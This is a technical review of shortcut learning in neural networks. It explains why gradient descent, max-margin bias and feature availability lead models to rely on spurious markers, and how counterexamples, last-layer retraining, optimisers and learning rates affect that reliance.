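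*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a feature as spurious if, in training, it carries information about the label that the core (intended) feature lacks, but in use it carries no such information. This definition fits the ink but not the white square on the cars. If a car's shape is enough to determine the label, the square can't add any information, so relying on it would not count as shortcut learning, even though the model fails once the square is gone. The definition therefore covers reliance that the training data justify but misses some of the clearest cases of unnecessary reliance.

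Many researchers study a case in between, where the intended feature predicts the label perfectly and the marker does not. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls this one of the most canonical cases, and notes that a learner can use the examples that conflict with the marker to avoid relying on it. The best predictor would ignore the marker, so any reliance on it is unnecessary.

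Puli and colleagues showed that such reliance occurs even in a very simple model. Each of their 1,000 training examples was a list of 300 numbers with a label of $+1$ or $-1$. One number was equal to the label. Another, the marker, had the same sign as the label in 90% of examples and was ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise. They trained a linear model, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, so the perfect solution was to put all the weight on the number equal to the label.

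The model reached 100% accuracy in training but stayed below 40% on test data in which the marker agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It was about 90% accurate on new examples where the marker was right and about 30% accurate on those where it was wrong. It had used the marker for most of the training examples and memorised the hundred or so exceptions by fitting the noise in them. Its final training loss was around one billionth, so training hadn't stopped too early.

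A test set marked in the same way would partly reveal this fault. Given the two group accuracies, the model should score about 84% on new data from its own training source, while a model using the perfect feature would score 100%. But someone who didn't know that 100% was possible might be satisfied with 84%.

### Are the data at fault?

One could object that the model makes no mistake here. Its developers wanted correct labels and it supplies them, so if a white square predicts "car", the blame lies with whoever put the photographs together. For a perfect marker, this objection is largely right, since the rules fit the training examples equally well. It is also right that some reliance on an imperfect marker is justified, because a model that ignored the 80/20 watermark would predict its training data less accurately.

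Still, it is often hard to say what is wrong with the data. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) selected real chest X-rays so that every patient with an enlarged heart had been X-rayed from front to back and every healthy patient from back to front, without changing any pixels or labels. The network they trained was 97.9% accurate on validation images with the same pattern and 39.6% accurate on 53 images that reversed it. A network that used only the direction of the X-ray would have got nearly all of those 53 wrong, so this one had also learned something about hearts. Every image and label in the training set was correct, but two combinations of diagnosis and X-ray direction were missing, and nobody would notice that without already suspecting that direction mattered.

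Cleaning the data therefore takes the same knowledge that the model lacked. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) argues that almost every individual input feature in language data has some correlation with the label, so deciding which correlations are a threat takes knowledge of the subject. Using a larger data set does not solve the problem, because even very large ones usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts, according to Geirhos and colleagues.

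The objection is weakest against excess reliance. Puli and colleagues' data contained a feature that predicted the label perfectly and about a hundred examples where the marker was wrong, but the model still relied on the marker. Different learners can also get different rules from the same data. A convolutional network could not have used the location rule for stars and moons, because its design makes location hard to use. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) partly blames training a classifier only to predict the label, since a cue that fits most examples leaves little loss to push the model towards anything else. The paper's alternative is a generative classifier, which models what the inputs of each class look like.

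### What would break the tie

For a perfect marker, the missing information can be an unmarked car, a marked cat, or a statement from the designer that the square doesn't matter. The two pictures provide different information, because four simple rules fit a training set of marked cars and unmarked cats, and those rules differ on the missing combinations.

| Answer "car" if the picture has | Unmarked car | Marked cat |
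|---|---|---|
| The shape of a car | car | cat |
| A square | cat | car |
| Either one | car | car |
| Both | cat | cat |

A model that requires the square gets unmarked cars with the label "car" wrong, but one that answers "car" for either the square or the car's shape gets them right. Marked cats rule out any model that answers "car" whenever there is a square, but not one that requires both the square and the shape. The training set needs both kinds of image to leave the shape as the only cue that fits.

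A stated preference can be a penalty, as when Ross and colleagues penalised sensitivity to the decoy squares, or a network design that cannot easily use the cue. Either works only if someone knows about the cue and is sure that it is irrelevant. A model can safely ignore a planted square, just as it can ignore punctuation in a review. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, contrast such punctuation with a word such as "not", which even an ideal reader needs, although the word alone doesn't determine whether a review is positive.

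In principle, very few examples are enough. If the only candidates are an animal classifier and a background classifier, one labelled picture of a cow in the desert decides between them. Lee and colleagues use this idea to train one network with two outputs. Both outputs must fit the labelled data, but training also pushes them to be statistically independent on unlabelled pictures from the setting where the model will be used. A person then labels the pictures on which the outputs disagree most. In tests where the cue went perfectly with the label, four such labels gave better results than two methods of further training that used 128. For the method to work, the unlabelled pictures must already include some cows in deserts.

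Models also benefit from having learned useful features beforehand. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) let models request labels for the examples they were least certain about. Models pretrained on other data needed up to five times fewer labels this way, while models without pretraining gained nothing or got worse. The pretrained models benefited because they tended to pick examples that separated the possible tasks.

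Zhang and colleagues tested how counterexamples change the effect of a planted marker. They trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, then continued training with a faint four-by-four patch on every automobile. Adding the patch to pictures of other things changed 33.5% of this network's answers, compared with 1.2% for a network that had never seen the patch. They then trained the first network further on a small set of pictures, half unmarked automobiles and half other objects with the patch. The share of changed answers fell to about 10%, and accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5%.

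The control used the same pictures without the patch on the other objects. It lowered the share of changed answers by only 8.7 points, compared with 23.4 for the counterexamples, which did better in all five repetitions. This fits the table above, since unmarked automobiles alone cannot rule out the "either one" rule. But the remaining 10% is still about eight times the level of the network that never saw the patch. The corrected network had also learned to recognise automobiles before the patch appeared, which probably made it easier to correct.

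Counterexamples can have much less effect when they are a small part of the training data from the start. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained networks from scratch to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones. A strong watermark appeared on 98% of the smiling faces and 2% of the unsmiling ones, so eight of each kind among the 800 training images went against the pattern. The network was 94% accurate on validation images with the same pattern but 51.3% accurate on a balanced test set, barely above chance.

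The training objective accepts the marker partly because using it alone removes about 86% of the loss. A model that uses only the watermark and predicts the likelier label with a probability of 98% has an average loss of about 0.10, compared with 0.69 for a model that has learned nothing. Most of the remaining loss comes from the sixteen exceptions, and a network can remove it by memorising them. This seems to have happened in another of the experiments, where the task was to judge the brightness of a small red square and the misleading cue was the brightness of the background. The network classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions, but scored only 51.1% on the balanced test.

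Delzer and Bender also compared ways to repair these networks. The figures below are accuracies on the balanced tests.

| Repair | Red squares | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Retrain the last layer on 32 balanced images | 52.1% | 57.5% |
| Penalise sensitivity to the cue | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| Add generated counterexamples | 94.5% | 79.6% |

Retraining the last layer comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), which proposes keeping a network's learned features and relearning only their weights, on a small set with equal numbers of every combination. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) reply in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that the retrained network is still susceptible to misleading cues. The comparison in the table is a hard test of the method because the 32 images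 came from the network's own training set. On a medical data set with 372 balanced images, the method raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%.

The method in the bottom row did best, but it used many examples. A program altered each picture four times, each time until the network's answer changed. A second network, trained on balanced data as a stand-in for a human expert, then checked whether the true label had changed. If it had not, the altered picture was added to the training set with its old label.

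The share of counterexamples may matter as much as their number. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) trained on a carefully chosen tenth of Waterbirds, a collection of pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose by 11.33%, even though they added no pictures.

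Developers need counterexamples to check a repair as well as to make it. Delzer and Bender had only two validation images for each rare combination, so one image could change that combination's accuracy by 50 percentage points. They concluded that these accuracies were an unreliable basis for choosing between versions of a model.

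## Why does gradient descent learn the marker first?

When two rules have the same loss, which one gradient descent learns can depend on the path it takes from its starting weights. A model with two weights shows how that path can lead to the rule that uses the marker.

### Two features that always agree

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a car and $-1$ for a cat, and describe each picture with two numbers, the marker $3y$ and the intended feature $y$. Both have the same sign as the label, but the marker is three times as large, like a bright square next to a faint outline. The model multiplies the marker by a weight $w_m$ and the intended feature by a weight $w_s$, adds the results to get a score, and predicts "car" if the score is positive.

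The margin of an example is its score times its label. It is positive when the answer is right, and it grows as the model becomes more confident. In this data set every picture has the same margin,

$$\gamma = 3w_m + w_s.$$

The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\gamma})$, is the cross-entropy loss for two classes. With small steps, gradient descent on this loss changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{dw_m}{dt} = 3\,\sigma(-\gamma), \qquad \frac{dw_s}{dt} = \sigma(-\gamma), \qquad \sigma(-\gamma) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma}}.$$

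Both weights start at zero, so the marker's weight $w_m$ is always three times the shape's weight $w_s$. The marker is also three times as large as the shape feature, so it contributes nine times as much to the margin. When $w_s$ reaches 0.1, $w_m$ is 0.3, and the shape and marker contribute 0.1 and 0.9. If the model now gets a picture of a cat with the marker, the marker adds 0.9 to the score, the cat's shape subtracts 0.1, and the answer is "car".

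The factor $\sigma(-\gamma)$ determines how strongly the examples affect the weights. It is 0.5 at the start and about 0.018 at a margin of 4, and it depends only on the total margin, whichever feature produced it. Once the marker has made the model confident, the intended feature's weight therefore grows slowly. Solving the equations gives $\gamma + e^{\gamma} - 1 = 10t$, so the margin reaches 4 at $t \approx 5.8$, when the intended feature's weight is 0.4. Without the marker, the same amount of training would bring that weight to about 1.6. With the marker, training a hundred times longer only raises the weight from 0.4 to about 0.87, and the ratio of nine to one never changes.

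The gradients on the two weights would keep their three-to-one ratio under any other loss that depends only on the score and the label, because the score is three times as sensitive to one weight as to the other.

Gradient descent can also learn the marker first when the marker is sometimes wrong. Majority examples are those in which the marker agrees with the label, and minority examples are the rest. If a share $\alpha$ of the examples are majority examples, the initial gradient on the marker's weight is multiplied by $2\alpha - 1$, because the two groups push the weight in opposite directions. The marker's contribution still grows faster at first if $9(2\alpha - 1) > 1$, so the marker only has to be right in more than about 56% of the examples.

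Fazla and Hashemi prove a similar result for very wide neural networks whose weights barely move during training. In this setting, called the neural tangent kernel regime, a network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Their condition is $\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c$, where $\beta^s$ is the strength of the misleading feature and $\beta^c$ is that of the intended one. In the example above, the strengths would be the squared amplitudes, 9 and 1. When the condition holds, the expected loss is below $\log 2$ on majority examples and above it on minority examples for a period early in training. Since $\log 2$ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, training at first makes the model worse on the minority. On the Waterbirds pictures, their network's response to the background alone settled much sooner than its response to the bird alone.

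### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this kind of interference. It describes two features that differ in frequency, one present in every example of a class and the other in only some. As the network learns the common feature, its errors shrink, leaving too little gradient for it to learn the rarer feature properly.

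*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the idea to features of different strengths, using two classes of points on a plane shaped like interlocking crescents. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When the classes were just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network learned a nearly straight boundary that did not use the vertical axis and passed very close to the training points. Longer training, several standard forms of regularisation and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

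The formal definition compares networks at the end of training. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the data and $z_j^*$ the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

so that strengthening one feature weakens the response to the other. The paper proves that this happens in the neural tangent kernel regime when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the examples where they appear. Its features are directions that a matrix decomposition finds in the data, and they need not match what a person would call a feature. The decomposition would merge two cues that always occur together in the same proportions into one direction, so the theorem does not strictly cover the two-weight model, although the shrinking pull is the same.

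The paper's remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on the network's weights with a penalty on the square of its score. This makes the network less likely to become very confident through one feature. Spectral decoupling restored the curved boundary between the crescents, but it would not help the two-weight model, because a penalty on the score also acts on the weights in a three-to-one ratio.

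### Why a perfect intended feature can still lose

Minority examples should correct the marker's early lead. Suppose that 10% of examples are minority examples and the model uses only the marker, with a margin of $\gamma$ on the majority and $-\gamma$ on the minority. The majority raises the marker's weight with a pull of $0.9\,\sigma(-\gamma)$, and the minority lowers it with a pull of $0.1\,\sigma(\gamma)$. The two pulls are equal when $e^{\gamma} = 9$, which is a margin of about 2.2. Beyond that point the marker's weight falls, while both groups continue to raise the weight of an intended feature that is always right. In a model with only these two features, the intended one eventually outweighs the marker.

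Puli and colleagues explain why the model relied on the marker in their linear experiment, even though the marker was right only 90% of the time. Their argument is about where training ends up, so it doesn't depend on which feature the model learns first. When a linear model can classify all its training examples correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss moves towards the max-margin solution. This is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

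A preference for small weights favours large features. In the two-weight model, the intended feature alone needs a weight of 1 to reach a margin of 1. The max-margin solution is $w_m = 0.3$ and $w_s = 0.1$, which reduces the sum of squared weights from 1 to 0.1. Puli and colleagues' marker had an amplitude of 10, so a marker weight of 0.1 was enough for the majority examples, and its square is a hundredth of what the intended feature alone would need.

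The model can correct the minority examples through the 298 noise numbers in each example. Adding a small multiple of one example's noise, times its label, to the weights raises that example's margin in proportion to 298, because the noise matches itself in all 298 places. Another example's noise matches it only by chance, so that example's margin changes by roughly the square root of 298, or 17, on the same scale. The model can therefore memorise each minority example without much effect on other examples.

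Their theorem states when this combination needs smaller weights overall than relying on the perfect feature. The training set must be large enough, fewer than a tenth of its examples can be exceptions, each example must have enough noise numbers relative to the number of exceptions, and the marker must be large enough. With high probability, the marker then contributes more to the max-margin solution than the perfect feature does. The memorised noise doesn't help on new exceptions, and accuracy on them is at most 50%. The result does not require a model with more weights than examples, which researchers had often blamed for such failures.

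Puli and colleagues conclude that maximising the margin is the wrong preference when the intended feature determines the label. A model that uses only that feature can give every example the same margin, whereas using the marker raises the margin on the majority and lowers it on the minority. They prove that in their linear task, when each input has fewer numbers than there are training examples, a classifier with equal margins on all training examples must use the intended feature alone. They therefore designed loss functions that start to rise again once a margin passes a threshold. On several image and language tasks, these did as well as or better than methods that need more computation because they train a model twice. This remedy also needs training examples in which the marker disagrees with the label, because with a perfect marker every example can have the same margin whichever feature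 the model uses.

### A network that could learn the harder rule

In these linear models, both features are easy to read and differ only in size. But the shape of a car is harder to extract than a white square, because no single pixel reveals it. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) study data in which one input number separates the classes at a single threshold, while others separate them only with a more complicated boundary. They prove that, for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer and under some technical conditions, if training converges, the final network uses only the simple number, however many of the complicated ones would also classify the data perfectly.

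LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow the training of a finite network step by step. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two numbers differ and $-1$ if they are the same, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone gives any information about the label, and no weighted sum of the two computes it. The third number is the marker, which equals the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the examples. The remaining numbers are random. Since all the numbers have the same size, the marker's advantage is that a model can use it on its own.

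The network has two layers and computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j^{T}x).$$

Each of the network's $p$ neurons forms a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces a negative sum with zero, and multiplies the result by an output weight $a_j$. LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers with the logistic loss and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. Each batch contains new examples, so the network cannot succeed by memorising old ones.

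Training has three phases. In the first, which is very short, each neuron's weight on the marker takes the same sign as its output weight. Neurons that raise the score then respond to a positive marker, and those that lower it respond to a negative one.

In the second phase, the weights on the marker grow exponentially, because each step increases them in proportion to their current size. The part of each neuron that detects XOR can also grow exponentially, but it starts far behind. An input pushes a neuron towards XOR only if its first two numbers decide whether the neuron's sum is above or below zero. On all other inputs, the neuron acts as a plain weighted sum or does nothing. With many random numbers in the sum, inputs that push towards XOR are rare at first, so the initial push towards XOR is weaker than the push towards the marker by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. By the end of the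 phase, the marker determines the network's answer on a typical input.

The third phase takes up most of the training. The margins are now close to some value $\bar\gamma$ on majority examples and $-\bar\gamma$ on minority examples, and the marker's weight $w_3$ changes at each step roughly in proportion to

$$\eta\,w_3\,\big(1-\lambda-\sigma(\bar\gamma)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the size of the step. The bracket is the same balance between majority and minority as in the linear model. As the majority margin grows, the marker's growth slows, but the growth of the XOR part shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-\bar\gamma}$. It was slow in the second phase, and now the marker actively suppresses it.

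The theorem says that after a number of steps on the order of $\log(d)/\eta$, with a probability of at least $1-d^{-C}$ for some constant $C$,

$$\text{majority accuracy} \ge 1-d^{-C}, \qquad \text{minority accuracy} \le d^{-C}.$$

As $d$ grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority. An earlier theorem showed that a network of this kind learns XOR from about this much data when there is no marker, so the failure isn't due to too few examples or too small a network.

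The theorem requires the share of minority examples, $\lambda$, to shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as the inputs get longer, so it does not cover any fixed share, even one as small as 2%. The analysis of the first two phases does not need this assumption, and the marker still gets its early lead when the share is constant. The theorem also covers training only up to the stated number of steps.

With a constant share, the marker stops growing when the margin reaches

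$$\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This equals the log-odds of the label given the marker alone, calculated in the same way as the weight of $\ln 4$ for the 80/20 watermark. At that point the minority examples still have large errors, and they continue to push the network towards XOR.

LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network then learns the intended rule, XOR. In simulations with 100 input numbers and ten neurons, several neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps when exceptions were common enough. The network formed separate groups of neurons for XOR and for the marker, and kept some response to the marker. They also analyse one idealised neuron, in which the XOR part grows exponentially at a rate of $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*$. If the XOR part starts at 0.001, this formula implies that it takes about 4.6 times as long to overtake the marker when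 the share of exceptions is 1% as when it is 10%, and about 31 times as long when the share is 0.1%. They have not proved that the full network learns XOR.

But more training does not always help. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) also study two-layer networks in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*. They prove that early in training the important neurons gather around a few directions, and that adding neurons does not add directions. For data with an XOR-like pattern, the preference for simple features becomes stronger late in training, under an assumption they checked by experiment. Their experiments with images that combine a digit and a photograph support the idea that features from the middle of training transfer better to new tasks. They train on a fixed set of examples, while LaBonte and Muthukumar draw new ones at every step, and this difference may matter.

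### Is the intended feature missing or merely unused?

A network whose predictions follow the marker may have failed to learn the intended feature, or it may have learned the feature but given it too little weight. Last-layer retraining can help distinguish these cases. The last layer is a linear model on the features that the earlier layers compute. If a new last layer trained on balanced data can classify minority examples, the earlier layers already contained the information needed to do so.

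*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* reports evidence that networks often learn the real features even when they rely on a misleading cue. The experimenters measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and misleading cue. A network trained on Waterbirds pictures in which the background always matched the bird scored 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on birds without backgrounds. The network was pretrained on a large photograph collection, so it may already have had useful bird features before it was trained on Waterbirds.

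They therefore also trained smaller networks from scratch on Dominoes, a set of two-part images. The top half shows the marker, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half shows the intended feature, which depends on the version of the dataset: one of two other digits, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the marker always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Training a new last layer raised it to a high level for the digits and the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks. When the marker matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the new layer came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three versions.

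A network can therefore contain the intended feature without using it, even when its accuracy is 0%. The feature can also be largely missing when the marker is perfect and much simpler than the intended feature, as with a digit next to a photograph of a truck. A test that only removes the marker can miss a feature that is present, because the network may still respond to the blank space. For example, a blank top half looks more like a 1 than a 0, since a 1 has fewer white pixels, so a network that relies on the top half may still answer as if it saw a 1.

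When used as a repair, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on the standard Waterbirds set. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue was gender, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%. The gains on two language tasks were smaller, about 9 and 15 points.

Le and colleagues tested the method on photographs of skin lesions. In their training data, nearly half the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and no malignant lesion did. To complete the balanced sets, they pasted patches onto some of the pictures of malignant lesions.

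| Test pictures | Original network | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The worst group improved by 21 points, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by 17. Le and colleagues examined individual neurons. Some responded only to patches and some only to lesions, and the new layer could drop or keep these as needed. Others responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. A new last layer can change the weight of such a neuron but cannot separate the two responses. Le and colleagues identified these neurons with heatmaps, which they acknowledge may be inaccurate.

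The accuracy figures are a further reason for doubt. The original network classified malignant lesions at least as accurately with a pasted patch as without one, although a patch that signals "benign" should lower accuracy. After retraining, its accuracy on malignant lesions was 13 points higher with a patch. The two rows come from different pictures, but a gap this large suggests that the new layer had learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. If so, the repair introduced a new marker, because pasted patches appeared only with malignant lesions in the retraining data.

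It was also unclear why retraining sometimes helped even when the new data seemed as unbalanced as the old. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no support for their first explanation, neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single average. They had suspected that majority examples would dominate that average, while data the network had not seen would stay varied and let a new last layer find a boundary with a better margin. On four standard data sets, collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training, and the new last layer approached its max-margin solution extremely slowly.

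The new layer did no better than the old one when the retraining data had the same mix of groups as the training data, but it did much better when the groups were more balanced. Two methods that seemed to work without group labels turned out to balance the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the first model got wrong. These results fit the two-weight model, because retraining a linear layer on the same biased data recreates the conditions that favoured the marker. Balanced examples supply the missing information, and the earlier layers determine how many are needed.

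### How the optimiser and learning rate matter

The argument assumes ordinary gradient descent, in which a weight with a larger gradient takes a larger step. Adam, a widely used alternative, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients, so its first step moves every weight by the same amount. In the two-weight model, equal steps would give equal weights and reduce the marker's lead from 9:1 to 3:1. The marker would still determine the classification of a picture where the two cues disagree.

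*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that the difference can be larger in a two-layer network. Its data have one cluster of points for the first class and two for the second, and the best boundary between the classes has a bend. Gradient descent produces a straight boundary that uses only one of the two informative input numbers. A simplified form of Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, produces a bent boundary that uses both. The proofs assume unlimited data, a fixed output layer and a simpler loss than cross-entropy, but experiments without these simplifications gave similar results.

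They also planted a marker in handwritten digits. Zeros had a two-by-two-pixel red patch in the top-left corner, and ones and twos had a green patch. On test images with the colours swapped, a network trained with SGD was 66.6% accurate and one trained with Adam was 86% accurate. A network that used only the patch would have scored zero, so both networks had learned a good deal about the digits.

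The gap in worst-group accuracy was harder to close on Dominoes images with cars and trucks, where the digit matched the label in 95% of the training examples.

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit replaced with black | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| New last layer, ordinary images | 71.0% | 84.7% |

Adam improved all three results, but the network trained with it still got most of the minority images wrong until it had a new last layer. The optimiser therefore affected both which features the network learned and how much weight it gave them. Adam did not restore the curved boundary in the crescent experiment, so its advantage is not universal. Adam and SGD also need different learning rates, and the choice of rate has its own effect.

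*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports that larger rates reduced reliance on misleading cues across several types of network and data. The proposed explanation begins when the network has learned the marker but not the intended feature. A large learning rate makes the network's scores grow quickly, so it becomes confident in its predictions, including its wrong ones on the minority. When the margin is $+1$ on a majority example and $-1$ on a minority example, the logistic loss on the minority example is about four times as large. At $+4$ and $-4$, it is more than 200 times as large. A few minority examples can then dominate a batch, and the large updates they cause disrupt the part of the network that relies on the marker. With a small rate, the network can memorise the minority examples and keep relying on the marker.

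In support of this, networks in the learning-rate experiments did better on balanced test data when minority examples made up a larger peak share of a batch's loss. This is a correlation across training runs, and the experimenters say they do not have a complete explanation. Training also breaks down when the learning rate is too high. The proposed mechanism needs exceptions to the marker in the training data, and these made up 2.5% to 10% of the examples in the main tests with planted cues. A perfect marker causes no confident mistakes during training, so a larger learning rate has no such errors to amplify.

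## Which markers win over the intended feature?

Some planted markers dominate a model's predictions and others barely affect them, and how well the markers predict the label doesn't fully explain the difference. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity, which is how often the feature alone gives the right label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. A white square on 90% of cars and 10% of cats has a predictivity of 0.9 at any brightness, but a bright square is more available than a faint one.

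### Two features with separate controls

To vary the two properties independently, Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data. Each example starts as two hidden numbers, $z_m$ for the marker and $z_s$ for the intended feature. For an example with label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and its centre at $y\mu_i$. The sign of the number is the best guess at the label from that feature alone, so the predictivity is

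$$\rho_i = P\big(\mathrm{sign}(z_i)=y\big) = \Phi(\mu_i),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A centre at 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and one at 1.04 gives 0.85.

The model never sees these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_m u_m z_m + \alpha_s u_s z_s,$$

in which $u_m$ and $u_s$ are random directions of length 1. Raising the amplitude $\alpha_m$ makes the marker more available without changing how often it is right. A second way to change availability is nesting, which passes a feature through the layers of a random network before adding it to the input, so that the model has to undo those layers to recover it. By analogy, a white square has almost no nesting and the shape of a car has a lot.

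A fair measure of bias has to allow for justified reliance. In the main experiments the intended feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and the two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. If the marker's predictivity is 0.85, the best possible rule for such data gives the intended feature about two and a half times the weight of the marker, but it does use both. Hermann and colleagues found this best rule with linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for drawing a straight boundary between two bell-shaped clouds of points. They then tested the rule and the trained model on a grid of 900 combinations of $z_m$ and $z_s$ and computed

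$$R = \frac{2}{n}\Big(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{m,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big|\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of grid points and $\hat y_i$ is the decision at point $i$, coded as 0 or 1. A model that uses only the marker has $R=1$, and one that uses only the intended feature has $R=-1$. The shortcut bias is the model's $R$ minus that of the best rule.

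When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the one that was more available. With a large enough difference in amplitude, they relied more on the marker even when it was less predictive. One such network had a bias of 0.53. The bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear units (ReLU or tanh) than in purely linear ones. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. In the nesting experiment, where both features had the same amplitude, networks relied more on the less nested one.

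The same effect appeared in pictures. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions on a blank image. The circle's colour encoded the marker, and the square's colour encoded the intended feature. The larger they made the circle, the more ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, was biased towards it. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network was biased towards the circle even if its colour predicted the label less reliably than the square's.

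### The condition for a ReLU network

Hermann and colleagues also derived a condition for when availability wins. They studied very wide networks with one hidden layer and asked how much the learned function changes when one feature is rescaled. Let $\zeta_i$ be this sensitivity for feature $i$, and let $a_i$ be the feature's amplitude. For ReLU units they found

$$\mathrm{sign}\big[(|\zeta_m|-|\zeta_s|)(a_m-a_s)\big] = \mathrm{sign}\big[(a_m^2\mu_m^2-a_s^2\mu_s^2)(a_m-a_s)\big].$$

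The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplitude and class separation, $a_i\mu_i$. Equally predictive features have the same $\mu$, so the one with the larger amplitude wins. A marker with a predictivity of 0.6 has $\mu_m = 0.25$, while an intended feature with a predictivity of 0.9 has a $\mu$ of 1.28. The marker therefore needs about five times the intended feature's amplitude to win.

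The condition gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The derivatives that Hermann and colleagues used to measure sensitivity are the same for both features up to the eighth and first differ at the ninth. The proof also uses a quadratic approximation of the ReLU network's kernel, the function that describes how such a network generalises from one input to another, and assumes that the examples of each class lie close together.

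### Why linear models look nearly unbiased

In these experiments, linear models had little shortcut bias even when the marker's amplitude was much larger. The larger marker dominated in the previous section's two-weight model, which is also linear, because both features there predicted the label perfectly, so amplitude could decide between equally good solutions. When the features are sometimes wrong and the classes overlap, the loss has a single lowest point. Making the marker ten times as large then only divides its best weight by ten, and the predictions stay the same.

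This argument depends on training continuing until the loss reaches its minimum. With an amplitude ratio of 64, the model learns from the weaker feature roughly 4,000 times more slowly, because learning speed is proportional to the square of the amplitude. A linear model whose training stopped early would still rely on the marker.

Hermann and colleagues also prove that a linear network has no availability bias, in the narrow sense that rescaling one feature changes the learned function no more than rescaling the other. Their formula for the function is proportional to $a_m^2\mu_m z_m + a_s^2\mu_s z_s$, so a marker with amplitude 3 has nine times the influence of an equally predictive feature with amplitude 1, exactly as in the two-weight model. This agreement is expected because the theorem assumes very little spread within each class, so the classes hardly overlap.

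Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, question that assumption, since real examples of a class are widely scattered. They describe the data as clusters, with large clusters for examples that have the misleading cue and small ones for the exceptions. For cluster centres at right angles to one another, the best linear fit under squared error gives the direction of cluster $k$ a weight of size

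$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{v+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ its centre and $v$ the average variance within clusters. Suppose that the centres lie at distance 1 from the origin, and compare a cluster holding 45% of the data with one holding 5%. With a variance of 0.01 the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, but with a variance of 0.5 they are 0.47 and 0.09. Scatter therefore makes even a linear model favour the majority's cue.

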